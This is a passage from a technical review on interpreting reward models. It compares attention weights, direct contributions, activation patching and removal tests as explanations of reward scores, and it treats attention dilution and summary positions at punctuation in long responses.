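For the helpfulness pair on Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but the late MLPs had almost no patching effect. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31 points), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention part (6.09), none of which had a notably large contribution.

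Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses. Patching all 64 components took about half an hour per pair, while computing the contributions took ten seconds. Even if the three pairs were a random sample, the 95% interval around Skywork's mean would run from about −0.73 to 0.21, and ArmoRM's from −0.58 to 0.52. Nadaf admits that the individual correlations are only point estimates but considers the overall conclusion robust, since contributions failed to predict effects in all six cases. The conclusion seems fair as a warning against using contributions as a substitute for patching, but there is too little data to say that the two rankings are opposed.

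Nadaf attributes the gap to redundancy. Parallel paths compensate when a late MLP is removed, but no later component can recover what an early layer failed to provide. This may be true of many components, but it can't be true of the last MLP, because only the final normalisation and the reward head come after it. If the 5.60 points are the difference between the last MLP's contributions to the two responses (the paper is ambiguous about this), swapping its output at the scoring position should lower the score by about 5.60, apart from any effect of the normalisation.

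The appendix offers a more mundane explanation. The library measures contributions only at the scoring position, but it patches the whole text. It copies the rejected response's activations position by position until the shorter text ends. If the rejected response is shorter, the copying stops before the end of the preferred one, and the scoring position keeps its original activation. The last MLP's measured effect is then exactly zero, however important the MLP is, because its outputs at other positions never reach the score. If the rejected response is longer, the scoring position receives an activation from the middle of a sentence instead of one from an end marker. The two measurements match properly only when both texts have the same length, and Nadaf doesn't give the lengths.

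Patching by position could also inflate the effects of the early layers. The twentieth word of one response is unrelated to the twentieth word of the other, so swapping the first MLP's outputs combines one word's embedding with the MLP's output for another at every position where the texts differ. An effect of 30.31 points is almost five times Skywork's average gap between preferred and rejected responses on helpfulness. Replacing good content with bad should lower the score by about that gap, so a drop this large suggests that the patched activations were less coherent than those from either response. The library has a tool that flags activations unlike those of normal runs, but the comparison used plain patching.

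A cleaner version of the experiment would use pairs of equal length that differ in one word, such as "Canberra" and "Melbourne", and would patch only the scoring position. The effects of patching the last layer should then nearly equal the differences in contribution, which would be a good check on the code. Any disagreement in lower layers would reflect a real difference between a component's direct contribution and its effect through the rest of the model.

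ArmoRM's final score weights 19 quality scores differently for each prompt, but the library uses the plain average of their 19 directions as the reward direction. Contributions and patching effects both use this average, so they can be compared with each other, but neither describes the score that ArmoRM gives.

The experiment ranked whole layers, not tokens, so it can't show whether attention weights are faithful, but it can help in choosing which layer to put in a heat map. For the correctness pair on Skywork, the three largest patching effects came from the attention parts of layers 11, 9 and 14 (counting from 0), at 15.75, 13.94 and 13.03 points. A heat map of the last layer would not show the attention in these layers. A map of the scoring position's attention in layer 11 might also miss the source of the effect, because patching covered all positions and the layer may matter for moving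 information from one word of the response to another. Patching layer 11 at the scoring position alone, and then at all the other positions, would distinguish this from an effect at the scoring position.

The data on contributions cover many more pairs and show large contributions from the MLPs. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributions for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of the three main categories. On Skywork, the three components most often in the top ten were MLPs in the last four layers in every category. Nadaf also applied the reward head to intermediate layers and recorded where the gap between two responses first reached half of its final size. This happened about 90% of the way through the layers on Skywork and between 64 and 78% on ArmoRM, where it varied much more.

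These results fit an account in which attention in the middle layers may bring the decisive information together and MLPs near the top turn it into reward. This would also fit Li and colleagues' finding that attention in ArmoRM's middle layers resembles their token weights most. But the patching evidence comes from one pair of responses and depends on a doubtful alignment of positions, so for now the account is only a hypothesis worth testing.

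### Rewards spread by attention

The remaining evidence is indirect. If attention weights identify the tokens responsible for a score, then giving those tokens more of the reward should help a language model learn. Chan and colleagues tested this on three tasks by comparing their attention-based rewards with ordinary RLHF, which gives the whole score at the last token, and with a version that divides the score equally among all tokens. The table gives the average reward during training with 95% confidence intervals.

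| Task | Shares by attention | Whole score at the end | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

Attention came first each time, but it had a large advantage over equal shares only for film reviews, where equal shares did worse than ordinary RLHF. In dialogue, attention gained 0.77 points over ordinary RLHF and equal shares gained 0.66. In summarisation, the differences were within the margin of error.

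The film review task is also the least like ordinary reward modelling. Its reward model was a small GPT-2 trained to classify reviews as positive or negative, and the reward was the difference between its two outputs. Sentiment often depends on a few words, so even a mediocre ranking of tokens might be much better than treating them all alike. Attention weights can therefore do better than uniform weights on this task without closely matching the causal ranking.

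In a further control on this task, Chan and colleagues divided the score among tokens using the attention weights of the language model being trained, which never learned to predict the reward. This did slightly better than dividing the score equally and about as well as ordinary RLHF, but clearly worse than using the reward model's own attention. The advantage of the reward model's attention therefore can't come just from giving content words more weight than fillers, since any competent language model's attention might do that. The reward model's weights seem to carry something specific to that model, though this could still be how they vary with position.

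Ruling that out would require two more controls, which the paper does not include. The first would shuffle the attention weights among the tokens of each response, keeping the rewards just as uneven but attaching them to the wrong words. The second would give each position the average weight it receives across many responses. If either control trained the model as well as the real weights did, the gain would not have come from which words received more reward.

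The proof that these rewards leave the best policy unchanged would hold for any weights, because the weights affect only how early in the response the reward arrives. The proof therefore doesn't help to settle whether attention weights explain the reward model's score.

That timing can make learning easier by itself. During training, a second network predicts how much reward is still to come, which is hard if all of it arrives at the end. Chan and colleagues found that this network's error was much lower with attention-based rewards on the dialogue task. When they forced the film reviews to be longer, up to 140–160 tokens, ordinary RLHF often found a good policy and then lost it. Every method that spread the reward remained stable, including the one that gave each token an equal share. The stability therefore comes from spreading the reward, whether or not the right tokens receive it.

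An automatic judge, AlpacaEval 2.0, also compared the answers of the trained dialogue models. The model trained with attention-based rewards won 69.3% of the time against the one trained with ordinary RLHF. Without the same figure for a model trained with equal shares, we can't tell how much of this is due to attention.

Training gains can also mislead in the other direction, by being small even when the token weights agree well with leave-one-out. OTPO's weights did agree well, at least by the reported 0.76. On AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length, ordinary DPO won 48.1% of comparisons and OTPO won 53.4%. But OTPO also gives both responses in a pair the same total weight, while DPO gives more to the longer one. When Li and colleagues kept this correction but weighted all tokens within a response equally, the win rate was 52.6%, so OTPO's token weights added only 0.8 points.

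So weights may improve training a good deal by spreading the reward even if they don't match the causal effects, and weights that do match may improve it very little. Koo and colleagues' direct comparison of attention and Shapley values is also inconclusive, because each did better on one dataset.

The evidence that reward placement matters for training is better for gradient-based rewards. When Wu and colleagues changed only the neutral token in their method, the trained model's average accuracy varied by 3.5 points. Every version spread the reward over the tokens, so the differences must come from how they divided it.

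## Long responses

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 reward models on comparisons in which the preferred response averages 3,208 tokens. At that length, attention weights shrink, and the effects of single tokens are often too small to measure.

### How weights shrink

Suppose one token's scaled query-key product exceeds every other token's by 4. Among $n$ tokens, its attention weight is $e^4/(e^4 + n - 1)$, which is 53% for 50 tokens and 5% for 1,000, although the head matches the token equally well in both texts. The token would need a lead of 7 to keep 53% among 1,000 tokens. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that the weight of a token with a fixed lead tends to zero as the text grows, and that only a lead that grows with the logarithm of the length prevents this.

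Weights from responses of different lengths therefore can't be compared directly. Multiplying each weight by the number of tokens is an obvious correction, but in this example it gives 26 and 52. A formula in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) can be rearranged into an exact one:

$$\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \ln(n-1) = -\ln \bar{r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average of $e^{-\Delta}$ over the other tokens, where $\Delta$ is the token's lead over each of them. The left side depends only on the weight and the length, and it equals 4 in both texts.

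An attention sink reduces the effect of length on attention weights. In the earlier example of a head that looks for insults, lengthening the insulting text from 200 to 2,000 tokens lowers the insult's weight only from 0.88 to 0.87, because most of the remaining weight was already on the sink. The sink should be excluded before the correction is applied.

Dilution can also reduce a token's real influence, as in the toy reward model, where the contribution $\alpha_i c_i$ falls tenfold along with the weight. But *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that dilution need not change a layer's output. In its memory task, normalisation can restore the diluted signal as long as the number of "write" instructions in the text stays bounded. The corrected weight therefore describes how well the head matched the token, and measuring the token's influence still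 requires the contribution or a removal test.

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes multiplying the query-key products by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length to prevent dilution. If the factor is 1 at 50 tokens, it is 1.77 at 1,000, which raises a lead of 4 to 7.06 and keeps the weight at 54%. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in very long inputs to dilution and tests this remedy among others. Skywork and other reward models built on Llama 3.1 use the ordinary softmax.

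### How far back heads attend

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each from four novels. Attention sinks received 60% of the attention, and the table breaks down the other 40%.

| Attended token | Share of non-sink attention (%) |
|---|---|
| The token itself | 7.2 |
| 1 token back | 8.1 |
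| 2–8 back | 18.1 |
| 9–16 back | 6.4 |
| 17–64 back | 12.7 |
| Content words 65 or more back | 18.4 |
| Function tokens 65 or more back | 17.3 |
| Other patterns, such as earlier copies of the same token | 11.7 |

About half of the non-sink attention went to tokens within 64 positions, so on average a nearby token got well over ten times as much attention as a distant one. If a reward model's scoring position behaves similarly, the last few sentences of a long response will look important whatever they contain. However, these figures are averages over every position in a base model, and an end marker trained to score the whole response might attend further back.

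The amount of attention distant text received was also a poor guide to how much the model used it. Distant content words and function tokens got similar shares of attention, but they differed greatly in how well they predicted the model's next word. Oskin built a rule that looks at the earlier place where 16 selected heads attended and copies whatever followed the current word there. It improved a simple forecast by about 1.6 percentage points, while rules based on attention to distant function tokens added at most 0.14. The selection picked 13 of those 16 heads on both halves of the data, all of them in layers 15 to 22, although the share of attention on distant content was about the same at every depth. A last-layer heat map could therefore show a normal amount of attention to distant text and still miss the heads that use it.

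In some models, certain layers can't attend to distant tokens. Gemma 2, the base of two reward models in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, alternates full-attention layers with sliding-window layers, where each position attends only to the latest 4,096 tokens. With an input of 6,000 tokens, the scoring position in a sliding-window layer gives the first 1,904 tokens zero weight, even if one of them determined the score. The start token is also outside the window, so these heads must put their surplus weight elsewhere. Averaging the two kinds of layer would halve the weights of early tokens regardless of their content, so each kind needs its own map.

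### Sentences summarized at punctuation

The scoring position can also put little or no weight on a decisive sentence that it can attend to, because a later token may already hold the information. The best evidence for such summary positions comes from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023). The paper tests Pythia-2.8b, a small language model, on stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the model must predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous.

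The next experiment replaced value vectors with those from a story with the opposite preferences, while keeping every attention weight fixed. Replacing them only at the words that state the preferences reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 38%. Replacing them only at the commas after those words reduced it by 37%, and doing both reduced it by 75%. The commas therefore carried about as much information about the preferences as the words did.

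Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text after each preference in their stories and compared the effect of the full stops with that of the phrases before them. The ratio of the first effect to the second rose from 0.29 with nothing inserted to 0.63 with 10 tokens and 1.15 with 22. If the trend continues, summary positions such as these full stops matter much more in a response of 2,000 tokens, but 22 tokens is a short distance and all the stories follow one template.

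A similar effect appeared in real film reviews. Among reviews that contained commas and that the model had classified correctly, removing the direction that encodes sentiment from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it from the commas alone lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half the full drop.

Other models seem to rely on punctuation much less. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on logic puzzles. They then set the vectors at full stops and question marks to zero, one layer at a time, and in separate tests kept only those vectors. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of a DeepSeek model's 24 layers, and none of a Gemma model's layers.

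The GPT-2 result probably overstates the role of summaries. Much of it comes from the last five layers at the question mark, which ends the prompt. If the classifier reads its answer at the last token, keeping that token's vector is bound to work in the last layers. A second experiment avoids this problem. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the first full stop with the one from another puzzle, then asked a question about the other puzzle's first sentence. In the DeepSeek model, the share of answers that followed the replacement rose from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then fell back. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while Gemma's answers hardly changed.

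*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and function words lowers accuracy on knowledge questions and on a task with 4,000-token inputs. This is weaker evidence because the deletions also make the text unnatural.

Nobody seems to have looked for summary positions in a reward model, but the test is simple. A researcher could score a response whose first sentence names Canberra, then score it again with Melbourne instead, choosing words with the same number of tokens. A third run would use the Melbourne version but replace the vectors at that sentence's full stop, in every layer, with those from the Canberra run. If the score regains most of what it lost in the switch to Melbourne, the full stop carries the information, and attention to it should count as attention to the sentence. Newlines should be tested the same way. Oskin counted all of them as sinks, but only the first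 had the very large vector typical of a sink, so later ones may well carry content.

### Removing sentences instead of tokens

If 5 points of a score were spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, removing one token would change the score by 0.005. Rounding in bfloat16 could easily hide such a small change. Long responses also tend to repeat information, so the remaining text often makes up for a missing word. Removing longer spans has larger effects and takes fewer runs. For a 1,000-token response, leave-one-out takes 1,000 runs with single tokens but only 20 with 50-token spans.

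Sentences are usually better to remove than fixed spans, because the remaining text stays grammatical. Removing one still shortens the response, which may affect the score. Replacing the sentence with a neutral one of the same length avoids this, though the neutral sentence may be irrelevant enough to lower the score. To see which effects are large enough to trust, one can paraphrase sentences without changing their meaning or length and treat the typical change in score as noise.

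*AttriBoT* saves more runs by working from paragraphs down to sentences. It removes each paragraph in turn, selects those with the largest effects, and tests single sentences only within them. For 20 paragraphs of 10 sentences, selecting three means 20 + 30 = 50 runs instead of 200. The method assumes that a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. This is risky for a reward model, because a paragraph whose merits and flaws cancel out would not be selected. *AttriBoT* also deletes the unselected paragraphs from the text before testing sentences. With a reward model, they should stay in the response, since the score may depend on whether it is complete.

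The attention map needs the same units as the removals. The obvious choice is the sum over a span $S$,

$$A_S = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{t,j}$$

which is also how Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat sentences in their method of learning a coefficient for each head. A sentence's sum includes its full stop, so it captures a summary stored there. It misses summaries stored further on, such as those that Tigges and colleagues found at a later mention of a person's name.

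Summed attention tends to grow with the length of a span, and so does the effect of removing it. If every token had the same weight and the same effect, $A_S$ and the span effects would correlate perfectly, even though attention would not distinguish any token from another. *LaPA²* (2025) provides a baseline of $m/n$, the expected share of attention for a span of $m$ tokens in a text of $n$ if all positions have the same expected query-key product. In a 1,000-token text, a 40-token sentence with a total weight of 0.08 has twice its baseline, while a 10-token sentence with 0.04 has four times its baseline and so ranks higher by this ratio despite its smaller sum.

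Dividing only the attention by length would bias the comparison the other way, because longer sentences would still have larger effects. One should either divide both by length, or leave both unchanged and check that attention predicts the effects better than sentence length does. Spans of equal length avoid the problem but cut through sentences. Long spans can also contain both merits and flaws, whose effects on the score can cancel while their attention weights always add up.

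In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared the attention each sentence received with its effect on later sentences. They used 20 long mathematical solutions by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, averaging 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences. To control for sentence length, they averaged the attention weights between two sentences over all pairs of tokens. They then picked the 16 heads whose attention was most concentrated on a few sentences. To measure a sentence's effect, they had the model rewrite the solution from that point 100 times and checked how its continuations changed.

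The average Spearman correlation between attention and the resampling effects was 0.22, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.30. Bogdan and colleagues chose the heads by the shape of their attention, without looking at the effects, so the selection can't have produced the agreement. Noise in the resampling would lower the correlation, but it is weak even allowing for that. A causal method, blocking all attention to a sentence, did no better. Its effects correlated with those from resampling at 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, so the low correlation for attention counts less against it. The model was also generating text, so its sentences could influence what came next in ways that sentences in a finished response can't.

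### Reward models with long inputs

Attention research on long-input reward models has mostly studied models that write out a verdict. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,900 examples with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Several such judges fell below 50% accuracy once the context reached 4,000 tokens, partly because they stopped following the required output format, which can't happen with a scalar head. Tang and colleagues also trained two scalar reward models on long examples, one of them a newer Skywork model. Each gained only about 2 points, which they attribute partly to its already high accuracy.

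They also compared attention with a gradient measure on a synthetic task, where the context included facts needed for the answer and misleading ones. The attention measure counted how many tokens of each kind were among the most attended. The gradient measure multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Some tokens had a strong influence according to the gradient measure but received little attention.

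Tang and colleagues conclude that the model answers wrongly because it attends to the wrong tokens. The same result could mean that the model used the right tokens but the raw attention weights didn't reflect this. Removing the facts and running the model again would help distinguish between these explanations, but they don't report such a test. Their formula uses the loss for predicting text, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to a scalar score.

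Huang and colleagues tested a scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, on responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false or harmful statement into one copy of a response and a similar but acceptable statement at the same place in another copy, then checked which copy scored higher. The total of 7,200 pairs is consistent with one error per pair, tested at one position for every 1,000 tokens. The model's accuracy held up fairly well as responses got longer, but it was higher for errors near the end.

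Dilution evidently doesn't stop the model from detecting one bad statement among thousands of tokens. But accuracy depends only on which copy scores higher, and because the two copies were otherwise identical, even a tiny difference was enough to rank them correctly. The same pairs could be used to measure the size of the difference. They would also suit a test of attention well, since both copies have about the same length and read naturally.

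Huang and colleagues suggest that late errors affect the score more because training pairs differ mostly in their later parts, which teaches the model to attend there. They report no attention weights, so this is a guess. The base model's bias toward recent tokens could also produce the pattern. One could test whether attention explains it by plotting the attention to the planted statement and the difference in score against the statement's position. If the difference shrinks for early errors but attention to them doesn't, attention at the scoring position can't explain the pattern.

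Position affects the scores of short texts too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that the accuracy of every reward model it tested depended on where the correct answer appeared in a list of options, and that the size of this effect varied between models.

A simple way to control for position in a long response is to compare each sentence only with others in the same fifth of the text. In a 100-sentence response, each fifth has 20 sentences, which still gives 190 pairs to rank.

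### The cost of long inputs

Full attention maps quickly become too large to store as responses get longer. For 8,000 tokens, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes about 65 billion weights, which take up 131 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Fast attention kernels such as FlashAttention avoid storing the whole matrix by processing the text in blocks, so they don't return the weights. Requesting the weights usually makes the software fall back on a slower implementation that needs far more memory.

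A map of the scoring position needs only one row per head, about 8 million weights or 16 megabytes in total. One can run the model with the fast kernel, save the keys and the last query in each layer, and compute that row separately. The calculation must use the model's positional encoding, scaling and mask, and for Gemma 2 also its cap on the query-key products. Comparing the result with the slow implementation on a short text will catch most mistakes.

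This shortcut doesn't work for rollout, which needs the rows of every position. Under Abnar and Zuidema's complexity formulas, a text ten times as long takes 100 times as much computation for rollout and 10,000 times as much for maximum flow. Rollout also drifts to the first token in decoders, so neither method is worth this much computation for a long response.

Removal tests take more compute on longer responses because they need more runs and each run takes longer. Because of the causal mask, removing a sentence can't change the vectors before it, so the model can reuse their saved keys and values and recompute only what follows. This saves about half of the work for sentences spread evenly over the response, and it avoids processing the prompt again. The gradient estimate needs no attention weights, so it works with fast kernels that support a backward pass. Adding up its token estimates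 within each sentence gives a quick first ranking. Exact removals can then check the top sentences and a random sample of the rest.
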